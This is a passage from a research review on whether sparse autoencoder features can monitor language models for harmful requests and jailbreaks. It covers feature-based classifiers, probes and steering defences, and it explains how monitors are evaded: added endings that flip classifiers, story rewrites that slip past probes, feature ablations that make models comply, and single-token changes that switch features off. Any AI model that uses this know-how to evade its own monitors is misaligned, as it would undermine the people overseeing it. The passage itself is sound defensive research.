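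Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this comparison favoured features because Bricken and colleagues pooled the raw activations the same way as the features, taking the highest value of each dimension, and single dimensions rarely mean anything by themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 of their datasets, using probes on 128 features. Pooled features beat the best probe on the last token's activation in 19.6% of cases, up from 2.2% without pooling. The figure fell to 8.7% when the competing methods also included a probe that learned which tokens to weigh most.

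Still, the Anthropic study contains some of the best evidence that features remain useful on disguised prompts. One test set consisted of synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64. The classifier using features had an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, compared with 0.90 for the one using raw activations. The gap was smaller on the original versions of the same prompts. A classifier that uses many features may include some that respond to the same meaning in different languages, even if others fail as the "living room" feature did.

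The result needs confirmation. The score combines translated and encoded prompts, so it doesn't show how well features worked on base64 alone or whether the model could read base64. The SAE was also unusually specialised, because 90% of its training mix was biology. A better way of combining the raw activations across tokens might have narrowed the gap.

Far fewer features can be enough for a rough classifier. Bricken and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no questions about single features. One tree used three features, all concerning dangerous pathogens and how to handle them. A person can follow such a tree easily, but the trees were less accurate than classifiers that weighed many features together. All three features also track the prompt's subject rather than the user's intent.

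### A weakness that both classifiers shared

Reading the features helped Bricken and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to a style of wording that had nothing to do with biology but happened to occur mostly in the harmless synthetic prompts. They wrote three short endings in that style and added each one to 300 harmful prompts, which gave 900 altered prompts. The classifier using features and the one using raw activations had both rated the original prompts as harmful, but both rated almost all of the altered prompts as harmless.

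The endings did not change the requests themselves, so the classifiers clearly failed to detect intent. Since both failed, the likely cause is the training data, not the SAE. When Bricken and colleagues instead used the weights of the raw-activation classifier to look for endings, the ones they found had little effect on either classifier. The features made the flaw easier to find, which helps a developer checking a monitor but would equally help an attacker with access to them.

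A developer who noticed the feature could stop the classifier from using it, much as Marks proposes. Bricken and colleagues tried this, and the retrained classifier did worse on most of the test sets. Those sets contained the same accidental pattern, so relying on it had improved the scores. Removing a misleading feature can therefore look like a mistake unless the test data lacks the pattern.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, and it performed about as well as the classifiers trained on features or whole activations. They suggest that the sparsity penalty makes feature values too small, so the error still contains a little of every active feature. Information in the error may therefore also be in the features.

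### Tampered images

Features had a clearer advantage in a study of images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) examines vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Attackers can alter an image so that the model describes something other than what it shows. The paper's detector, SAEgis, finds the 256 features whose activity rises most on altered images and counts how many are active on a new image. It flags the image if the count exceeds a threshold that about 2% of unaltered images would also exceed.

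The researchers compared this detector with a similar one that used raw activations, testing both on kinds of images and attacks not used to build them. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of altered images caught. A perfect detector scores 100. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published results.

| Detector | Familiar images and attack | New kind of image | New attack |
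| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw activations, one layer | 93.0 | 75.1 | 50.8 |
| SAE features, one layer | 93.7 | 88.4 | 56.0 |
| Raw activations, three layers | 98.0 | 82.2 | 98.0 |
| SAE features, three layers | 97.3 | 94.4 | 97.2 |

Features did much better on new kinds of images, such as when the detector learned from everyday photographs and was tested on medical images. On new attacks, both detectors did poorly with one layer and very well with three, so the improvement came from the additional layers and SAEs contributed little.

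The features worked outside the conditions in which researchers chose them, but the detector recognises tampering rather than harmful intent. A text version might help against machine-optimised suffixes, but it would be less useful against role-play, because harmless users also write role-play prompts. The detector needed at least 128 features for stable results, and the method doesn't label them. Reconstruction error hardly differed between altered and unaltered images, so it would have been useless for detecting tampering here.

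### Predicting success instead of intent

Linear probes do not always transfer well between jailbreak methods. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from the prompt whether each attack would succeed. On methods used in training, the probes reached at least 70% accuracy for all five models and more than 80% for three. On a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70% and sometimes below the 50% expected from guessing. Probes transferred better on a Mistral model with little safety training.

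In an earlier version of the study, by Kirch, Field and Casper in 2024, a linear probe on Gemma 7B had 93% accuracy on attack methods seen in training and averaged 64% on nine methods, each held out in turn. A small nonlinear probe fell from 87% to 59%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks succeed through different features of the prompt.

These results are compatible with the DeepMind experiment because they concern predicting whether an attack succeeds, not whether the intent is harmful. Every prompt in Kirch and colleagues' dataset contains a harmful request, so a perfect detector of harmful intent would flag them all and score 50% on a balanced test of success. To predict success, the probe must detect what makes the model comply, which may differ between a persona and a machine-optimised suffix even when the harmful request is the same.

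The probes may also have learned to predict an attack's success from the method used. On Gemma 7B, the best attack method succeeded 83% of the time, but the median was 4%. The activations also clustered by method, so a probe could predict success fairly well just by identifying the method. This would not help with methods missing from its training data, especially when half the test prompts succeed and half fail.

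Features chosen because they predict successful jailbreaks are likely to have the same problem, so they may work well on known attacks and fail on new ones, even if their labels are accurate. Harmful intent is a better target than jailbreak success for a monitor that must handle new jailbreak methods, although the two studies are only roughly comparable. Smith and colleagues held out two jailbreaks that left the request readable, while Kirch and colleagues held out many more methods and used a different measure.

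### The probes behind Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on versions of Gemini available to users. The paper's training data included plain requests and conversations that gradually became harmful, but no jailbreaks.

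They tested the probes on two kinds of disguised prompt. For the known jailbreaks, they applied published methods, such as adding a suffix, to harmful requests. For the story prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked each request naturally into a narrative, and an automated check confirmed that the model's answer was harmful. The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the prompts.

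| Classifier | Plain requests missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Story prompts missed | False alarms on harmless security conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 75.41% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 19.67% |

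The 70.48% in the top row is surprising given the near-perfect linear probe of Smith and colleagues. But these figures, unlike AUROC, depend on the alarm threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set to keep false alarms on ordinary prompts rare. Averaging scores over every token probably also contributes to the difference. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score +3, and a jailbreak adds 180 tokens that each score −1. The average is (60 − 180)/200, or −0.6, which looks harmless even though the probe gave the request itself a high score. The highest average over a short stretch of text would still be +3.

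As expected from this example, a linear probe that takes the highest running average misses far fewer jailbreaks, but it also flags three-quarters of the harmless security conversations. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study learns which tokens matter, averages over windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. It catches nearly all the known jailbreaks with far fewer false alarms.

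The selected probe misses 42.46% of story prompts, about 18 times its miss rate for known jailbreaks. Known jailbreaks often leave the request intact, while a story can reword it and spread it over many sentences. The 2025 DeepMind experiment had no such prompts among its held-out jailbreaks, so its AUROC of 0.999 does not measure how well linear probes handle rewritten requests.

Kramár and colleagues had the selected probe send the prompts it was uncertain about, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower estimated error than either had alone, at a small fraction of the cost of checking every prompt with Gemini. However, the margins of error overlap, and the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. None of the 16 classifiers in their main comparison uses SAE features, so it remains unknown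 whether a few features could catch the stories that the selected probe missed.

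## What changing features shows about jailbreaks

A feature can detect harm well without affecting the model's decisions. If a feature for chemistry terms is active on most harmful requests in a test set, a classifier will use it, even if the model would refuse the same requests with that feature switched off. To test whether a feature affects a decision, researchers change its value while the model runs and look at the output.

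*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a feature associated with "Sorry" and "Oops" was active on 97% of refusals, but pushing the model along its direction never produced an apology. The refusals opened with "As", which a different feature produced. These refusals seem to concern questions that the model cannot answer, not harmful ones.

### Steering, ablation and random features

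Ablation is the special case of steering that sets a feature to zero. Researchers usually leave the rest of the activation alone, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the new activation is

x′ = x + Σᵢ (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) dᵢ

where fᵢ is a feature's old value, fᵢ′ its new value and dᵢ its direction. In the toy example from the start, the activation was (2, 1), and feature 1 had a value of 1.5 and the direction (1, 0). Ablating it gives (0.5, 1). A quarter of the first dimension survives, along with all of the second. If a behaviour continues after an ablation, the cause could be another feature or something the SAE never encoded.

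If the behaviour does change, the experiment still needs a control, because any large change to a model's activations can disrupt its output and may stop it from refusing. The usual control is to change random features by the same amount. These features should be active on the prompt, since ablating an inactive feature changes nothing.

### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that cause refusals in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed a refusal direction in the same way as Coalson and Hong, and kept the 10 features at each layer whose directions were closest to it. They then estimated how much each feature raised the probability that the answer would begin with "I", as in "I cannot help", and kept the top 20. Multiplying the values of these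 features by a negative number made the models comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. When the researchers skipped the comparison with the refusal direction, the top features in Gemma often concerned creativity or programming syntax, and changing them had much less effect on refusals.

To separate harm features from refusal features, Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for each of seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. They called the features that appeared in every category refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and the others harm features. This sorting did not rely on the features' labels, which Yeo and colleagues distrusted for this purpose.

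They then multiplied the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the template tokens that close the prompt.

| Features changed | Fall in refusal features, Gemma | Fall in refusal features, Llama | Fall in probability of "I", Gemma | Fall in probability of "I", Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm features | 48% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Random features | 5% | 19% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

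This suggests that the harm features help to activate the refusal features. The random set was 100 times as large as the set of harm features, but the control may still be weak. If about 70 of an SAE's 65,000 features are active on a token, only one or two of the roughly 1,300 random features for Gemma would be active, and multiplying inactive features by −3 leaves them at zero.

The search also covered only features close to the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness partly separately from refusal, so the search could have missed features that represent harmfulness but have little to do with refusal.

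### What jailbreaks do to them

Yeo and colleagues took disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and had GPT-4o rewrite them in openly harmful terms. About 70% of the disguised requests succeeded on each model. The researchers kept the pairs in which the model refused the open version, then measured how much weaker the features were on the disguised version.

| Model | Refusal features, jailbreak succeeded | Harm features, jailbreak succeeded | Refusal features, jailbreak failed | Harm features, jailbreak failed |
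| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73% weaker | 49% weaker | 18% weaker | 30% weaker |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% weaker | 10% weaker | 10% weaker | 5% weaker |

The large falls in the refusal features are partly due to selection, because every successful jailbreak in the comparison has an open version that the model refused. The harm features matter more for detection. In Llama, they kept about 90% of their strength when a jailbreak succeeded, which is encouraging for monitoring. In Gemma, they lost half their strength, mostly at the template tokens.

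Yeo and colleagues suggest that the harm features weaken because SAE features tend to respond to particular tokens, and disguised prompts replace the harmful verbs. For instance, a feature labelled as concerning risky behaviour was active on "overdosing". They give examples but no count, so it is unclear how often harm features depend on single words.

Some rewrites also changed the request. One disguised prompt asks for a tool that creates many TikTok profiles and extracts videos "for data analysis purposes". GPT-4o's version asks for "unauthorized data collection" and calls the extraction illicit. The refusal features were 91% weaker on the disguised prompt, but it is also a less harmful request.

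A second experiment left the request intact and added a suffix with words such as "fictional" or "satirical". The full suffix weakened the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, the word "fictional" alone caused a large drop, and lowering the harm features after that made little further difference.

These models process text from left to right, so a suffix cannot change the features on the words before it. Any harm feature active on the request is still active there when the jailbreak succeeds, which is another reason for a monitor to check features on the request itself.

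### A probe that reads refusal

Yeo and colleagues also report that probes classify jailbreaks much more accurately when they use refusal features. They trained probes on openly harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on openly harmful requests and successful jailbreaks. On the jailbreaks, accuracy in Gemma rose from 0.52 with a dense probe to 0.85 with refusal features. In Llama, it rose from 0.03 to 0.66.

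However, they scored a probe as correct when it classified a successful jailbreak as harmless, because the model had not refused the request. A probe meant to detect harmful intent should classify that request as harmful. The table shows their scores converted into the share of requests that each probe classified as harmful.

| Probe | Gemma, open requests | Gemma, jailbreaks | Llama, open requests | Llama, jailbreaks |
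| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 85% | 48% | 97% | 97% |
| Refusal features | 88% | 15% | 83% | 34% |

If the probe on refusal features were used to detect harmful intent, it would miss 85% of the successful jailbreaks in Gemma and 66% in Llama. The probe measures whether the model is about to refuse, and the model doesn't refuse in a successful jailbreak. The result therefore doesn't contradict the DeepMind comparison, in which dense probes detected harmful intent better than a few features did.

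Llama's dense probe scores very well on this measure, but the test contained only harmful requests, so a probe that labeled every request harmful would score even better. A probe on random features labeled 99% of both groups harmful.

### Steering against jailbreaks

Changing features can also make a model refuse jailbreaks. Assogba and colleagues developed CC-Delta, a method that compares a harmful request on its own with the same words inside a jailbreak. It averages each feature's value over the request's tokens in each version and takes the difference. A feature that averages 4 on the plain request and 1 inside a role-play script has a difference of 3.

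They discard features that change in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflect formatting. They then use a statistical test to keep those that shift consistently in one direction, correcting for testing tens of thousands of features at once. They rank the remaining features by the median difference divided by the standard deviation. While the model runs, they multiply each top feature's average difference by a chosen strength and add the result to the feature's value, which moves the activation back towards that of the plain request.

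Assogba and colleagues selected the features with 404 requests in five wrappers, then tested the method on twelve attacks. Seven of these attacks, including all six that rewrite the request, were not used to select the features. They later added PAIR, in which another language model revises the prompt up to twenty times in response to the target's answers. They mainly compared the method with dense steering, which adds the average difference between whole activations. Safety is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score in percent. The table shows the safest settings that lowered general knowledge, instruction following and fluency by no more than 10 points each.

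| Model | Twelve attacks, no defence | Dense steering | CC-Delta | PAIR, no defence | Dense steering | CC-Delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 22.0 | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 17.3 | 18.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 17.3 | 21.1 | 36.4 |

CC-Delta beat dense steering in all four models on the seven attacks held out from training, but dense steering did better in Gemma 2 9B on attacks seen in training. With a permitted loss of 25 points, CC-Delta's safety score against PAIR in Llama was 66.7, compared with 18.3 for dense steering.

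Simpler defences are competitive. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly to Llama's prompt gave a safety score of 77.3 on the twelve attacks, better than CC-Delta's 74.1, with no loss of utility. Filtering prompts with OpenAI's moderation service gave scores of 79 to 84 across the four models, though Assogba and colleagues did not measure how many harmless prompts it would block.

At its strongest settings, CC-Delta scored about 99 for safety, but fluency fell to 20% or less, and to zero in two models. Gibberish counts as safe by this measure, so a control with random features would be valuable, but the published tests don't include one. They do show that how features are selected matters, because leaving out either token matching or the statistical test made the trade-off in Llama clearly worse.

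### Useful features with unrelated labels

Assogba and colleagues list the 25 highest-ranked features for Llama 3.1 8B. Four have no label because no activating texts were available. None of the 21 labels mentions harm, danger or refusal. The top feature's label concerns freedom of speech and assembly, and others concern music artists, health-conscious drinks, Java classes and circular shapes.

Some of these labels may be poor descriptions. Many of the texts behind the "music artists" label also mention dangerous behaviour or other sensitive topics. Some features may also have been barely active to begin with. On plain requests, 20 of the 25 features have average values between 10.7 and 11.0, which is surprisingly uniform for such different subjects. They may lie just above a shared activation threshold, so that a small change in the activation switches them off. In that case, their switching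 off would be a sign of the jailbreak, but the features wouldn't represent anything it hides.

A feature is useful if reading or changing it helps with a task, and interpretable if its label tells a person when it will be active. CC-Delta needs only useful features, and Assogba and colleagues deliberately ignored the labels when selecting them. For any fixed setting, the whole intervention amounts to adding one constant vector to the activation:

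v = α Σᵢ Δᵢ dᵢ

Here the sum runs over the selected features, Δᵢ is feature i's average difference, and α is the strength. Once someone has computed v, the model can run without the SAE. The features are a good way to find the vector even if nobody understands them. But a person who reviews prompts by reading feature labels needs to understand the features, and would learn little about a jailbreak from a label like "circular shapes".

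Assogba and colleagues found that all 25 features were weaker inside the jailbreaks, and 19 were never active there. Suresh and colleagues found more active features on successful jailbreaks than on failed ones. The two results are compatible because Assogba and colleagues measured features on the words of the request, while Suresh and colleagues measured them at the last token of the prompt. A jailbreak could suppress features on the request and activate others at the end of the prompt.

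### The cost of turning refusal up

A more direct defence is to find a refusal feature and hold it at a high value. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this with Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They asked the model for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. There were fewer than 100, and they tried raising each one separately. Five increased refusals. They chose the one with the strongest effect and tested it on WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that includes jailbreaks. The table also gives scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

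| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 35.56% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 68.00% | 83.50% |

Steering made the model refuse more often but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 with the feature held at 10, and 28 with it held at 12. Steering helped against Crescendo, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. Holding the feature at 12 cut the attack's average success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%, but the safety instruction did slightly better, at 29.4%.

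The steered model's test scores fell because it got more questions wrong, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers. On the multiple-choice questions, it picked C far more often than any other option. To check whether the refusal feature was to blame, they raised a feature for philosophy instead. The scores fell as much or more, and the model once credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a single feature to a high value, whatever it represents. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B did similar damage.

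CC-Delta often changes tens or hundreds of features. At the settings in the earlier table, it lowered MMLU scores by less than 3 points, but lowered scores on an instruction-following test by 7 to 9 points.

### Redundant features

Even when a feature affects refusal, other features may be able to take its place. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of features whose ablation turns a refusal into a harmful answer. Ablating these sets produced harmful answers to 33% of 861 harmful prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. As a control, ablating equal numbers of random active features produced harmful answers to five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

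In Gemma, 1,656 of the 2,538 features in these sets were inactive on the prompts, as were 77 of the 110 in Llama. Ablating these features still affected the results, even though their values were already zero. When Prakash and colleagues left them out of the ablation, the number of successes fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. Ablating the active features probably switches on some of the inactive ones, which then restore the refusal unless the researchers ablate them too.

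It is less clear what these redundant features represent. In Llama, most of the ones that switched on did so at the marker that opens the text. The model reads this marker before the request, so the activation there can't contain information about harm in the prompt. The features might support refusal in general, or they might be a side effect of the ablation. In Gemma, they switched on at a wider range of tokens. Raising their values at the opening marker made Gemma call meditation "potentially harmful" and, at higher values, refuse to discuss it.

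Prakash and colleagues tested only ablation, but jailbreaks also weaken refusal features, so they might activate redundant features as ablation does. If so, a monitor that tracked only one refusal feature could show its activation falling while the model still refused.

The labels again explain little. Of the 110 features in Llama, 22 had labels about punctuation and only seven had labels about harm, violence or safety, while 59 didn't fit any of the researchers' groups. Three people also judged which kinds of harm 70 features represented, 40 from the sets and 30 chosen at random. Their judgements matched the kinds of prompt that activated the features only 13.42% of the time. Part of the mismatch may come from the loose standard, which counted a feature as representing a kind of harm if it was active at all on prompts of that kind. By that standard, 15 of the 30 random features represented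 all five kinds.

Holding refusal features on can suppress a model's harmful answers. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) usually restored those answers by adding an optimised change to the activation. The change worked mainly through the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

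## Inputs optimised to change the features

Cui and colleagues altered activations directly, which only someone running the model can do. A user controls only the text, but can still search for wording that switches particular features on or off. Such a search has a different target from an ordinary jailbreak, and its success is evidence about a different question.

### Ordinary disguise and the worst case

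Role-play scripts and GCG suffixes are designed to make the model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, and any change they cause in the features is a side effect. An attacker who knows that a monitor reads features also wants to keep the monitored features inactive. Searching for a prompt that does both requires access to the model's activations and the SAE, or to close substitutes for them.

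For ordinary disguises, the natural measure is an average, such as the share of jailbreaks on which a feature stays active. For optimised inputs, it is the worst case that a search can find. Suppose a feature is active on 990 of 1,000 rewordings of a request. A user who picks one without knowing about the feature has a 1% chance of avoiding it. An attacker who can test all 1,000 will find the ten that don't activate it, so the feature can't be relied on to detect that attacker. A search that switches off a feature also doesn't show how often existing jailbreaks do so.

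Some cases fall in between. The endings that Bricken and colleagues added to harmful prompts exploited what their classifiers had learned, but people wrote them by hand. The detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* detects images optimised against the model, and it relies on different attacks activating some of the same features. Two similarly designed attacks activate almost the same features in an early layer, while a third shares fewer features with them in deeper layers. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for images that don't activate the features it relies on, which would be a harder test.

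### How a small change crosses a threshold

Suppose the activation has a length of 100, a feature's encoder direction w has a length of 1, and the encoder's score for that feature is 0.2 below the threshold at which it becomes active. A change in the wording then moves the activation by a vector δ of length 2, which has a cosine of 0.15 with w. The score rises by

w · δ = 1 × 2 × 0.15 = 0.3

The feature is now 0.1 above its threshold, so it is active, even though the activation has moved by only 2% of its length. The opposite change would deactivate a feature that had been 0.2 above its threshold.

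How noticeable the change is depends on the type of SAE. With ReLU, the new feature has a value of only 0.1, so it would come near the bottom of a list sorted by strength. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 5, the value jumps from 0 to 5.1. In a TopK SAE, a feature can also drop out because another feature's score has risen above it, even if its own score hasn't changed.

A random change would be much less likely to switch on this feature. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a random change of length 2 would move the score by only about 0.04. But an SAE has tens of thousands of features, and even a random change will switch some of them if enough are close to their thresholds.

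Strong features are harder to switch off. If a feature is 20 above its threshold, the change to the activation must have a length of at least 20, even when it points directly against w. If its cosine with that direction is 0.15, it must have a length of 133, which is longer than the activation. Thresholds therefore explain why weak features switch on and off, but not how a small change could switch off a strong one.

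Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with ordinary paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how far each active feature's score was above the cutoff, a distance they call the margin. When the text was paraphrased, 94.1% of the features closest to the cutoff switched off, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One feature with a margin of 0.022 fell from 128th, the last active place, to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

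Rare features, here those active on 0.5% to 5% of examples, were the least stable. When Huang and colleagues raised k, the number of features that can be active at once, from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497. The total number of features made little difference. Raising k also reduced reconstruction error, so a developer who chose an SAE for its accuracy would tend to get less reliable rare features. This could matter for monitoring, because features for serious harms are likely to be rare.

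These figures may not apply to a monitor that reads features token by token, because Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, although they had trained it on single tokens. The sensitivity of rare features also varied between models. With the largest SAEs tested, it was 0.93 in a small Qwen model and 0.65 in Gemma 2 9B.

Training can reduce the instability in some models. Huang and colleagues added a term that penalises the SAE when a feature active on a text falls behind its closest competitors on a paraphrase. On new texts, the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555. The same term helped only slightly in Qwen and not at all in Gemma. The test used ordinary paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether the improved features would stay stable on inputs optimised to change them.

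### Interference between features

An optimised input can reach a cosine of 0.15 by exploiting superposition. Because feature directions overlap, activating one feature slightly changes the scores of others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature j from an activation h as

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

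Here aⱼ is the strength of the feature itself, vⱼ is its direction, and the sum is the interference from all the other features.

The earlier example can arise entirely from interference. Suppose an input raises 25 unrelated features by 0.4 each, and each feature's direction has a cosine of 0.03 with the target feature's direction. Each adds only 0.012 to the target's score, but together they add 0.3. If the 25 directions are at right angles to one another, the whole change has a length of 2 and a cosine of 0.15 with the target. On ordinary text, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, but a search can select features whose overlaps add up.

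Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the same argument about the model's own computation. A network can learn negative biases that keep small amounts of interference below a threshold, but an attacker can coordinate many small contributions so that their total exceeds it.

The evidence comes mainly from toy networks and image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish more classes than they had dimensions, so the networks' representations of the classes overlapped. They then searched for small input changes that caused misclassification. These changes closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

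Their image classifiers complicate the explanation, because removing most of the interference gave little protection against attacks. When ten classes shared two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the pattern of an attack well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, so the attacks worked differently, but they were almost as effective. The classifiers labelled 13.8% of altered images correctly, compared with 11.5% with two dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the formula for the best attack does not by itself show that superposition is the cause. It also notes that the image experiments measured correlations with overlaps in the final layer and did not apply the formula to features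 inside the network.

Training a network on adversarial examples can reduce or increase superposition, the overlap between features. Gorton and Lewis found that it reduced superposition in toy networks. It also made the activations of an image classifier, ResNet18, easier for SAEs to reconstruct, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) estimated superposition from how evenly activity is spread over SAE features. Adversarial training decreased it when tasks were harder or networks were smaller. When the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, superposition increased, even though the networks became more robust.

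Stevinson and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with SAEs in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They took images that CLIP misclassified because of an attack and replaced CLIP's activations at one layer with SAE reconstructions. CLIP still misclassified 89% to 99% of the images, depending on the layer, so the reconstructions evidently preserved most of what the attack had changed. In language models, by contrast, inserting an SAE made text attacks less successful.

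### One changed token

Li and colleagues (EACL 2026) made the most direct measurement of how optimised inputs affect SAE features in language models. They tested how far changing a single token in a text could alter the active features, using JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and TopK SAEs for Llama 3 8B.

The texts came from four collections: requests, news headlines, film reviews, and short statements about the arts and sciences. For each combination of collection, model and SAE, Li and colleagues used 200 pairs of texts, such as a harmful request and a harmless one, or a business headline and a sports headline. They added a phrase asking what the sentence was about and read the features at the last token of that phrase. They changed each token of the text in turn, also tried adding one at the end, and averaged the results. An attacker could choose the most effective position, so the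 averages understate the worst case.

Their main measure is the concept overlap ratio, the share of the k most active features that two inputs have in common:

overlap = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If k is 50 and the two lists share 15 features, the ratio is 15/50, or 0.30. Li and colleagues set k to the number of features active on the second text of the pair. They chose pairs that started with a ratio below 0.30, or below 0.35 for Gemma 2 2B.

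When the aim was to move away from the original text, changing one token reduced the overlap with it to roughly 20% to 30%, about the same as between two texts on unrelated subjects. When the aim was to resemble the other text in the pair, the overlap with that text nearly doubled.

Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual features on or off, choosing five for each text. They succeeded with more than 60% of the selected features, and with about 90% when switching features off. They consistently failed only when switching on the features with the lowest values, probably because many of these never activate on any text.

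The deactivation result is more worrying for monitoring because strong features can be deactivated too. In a headline about Philippine shares, replacing the last word, "Percent", with "Explanation" moved one feature from 8th to 3,006th place. A fall that large probably requires a much bigger change in the activation than the 2% in the threshold example.

Texts optimised to change one model's features also changed the features of other models, though less strongly. An attacker without access to a monitored model might therefore have some success with texts optimised on a public one.

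### The synonym control

To measure how much a harmless change alters the features, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. The table shows the average overlap with the original.

| Model | Features in the SAE | Overlap after one synonym |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
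| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

About 30% of the list changed, but none of the selected features switched on or off. The features selected for deactivation were the most active on the original text, so the changes must have been further down the list. This fits the finding that features near the cutoff drop out first under a paraphrase. It also means that strong features switched off because of the search, not simply because a word was replaced.

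The control is only slightly encouraging about prompts disguised by ordinary rewording. A paraphrased jailbreak may replace nearly every word, and strong features that survive one synonym substitution may be lost after twenty. Li and colleagues did not run the control on whole paraphrases.

Adding a word can also considerably change which features are active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun with and without adjectives before it, as in "yellow shovel" and "shovel". The adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's features, whereas the noun would have kept them all if features simply added up. In the smallest model, most of the lost features that had been active in earlier layers had scores close to zero, so the adjective had weakened them without strongly opposing them. Bolik and colleagues concluded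 that neither interference nor feature absorption was likely to explain the whole effect.

### The probe control

A changed token might alter the features simply because it changes how the model represents the text's meaning. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations for each collection to detect a concept, such as whether a request was harmful. They then ran each probe on 600 altered texts. The table shows how much the share of texts the probe missed rose, in percentage points.

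| Concept | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Business headline | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive review | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Arts or humanities | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

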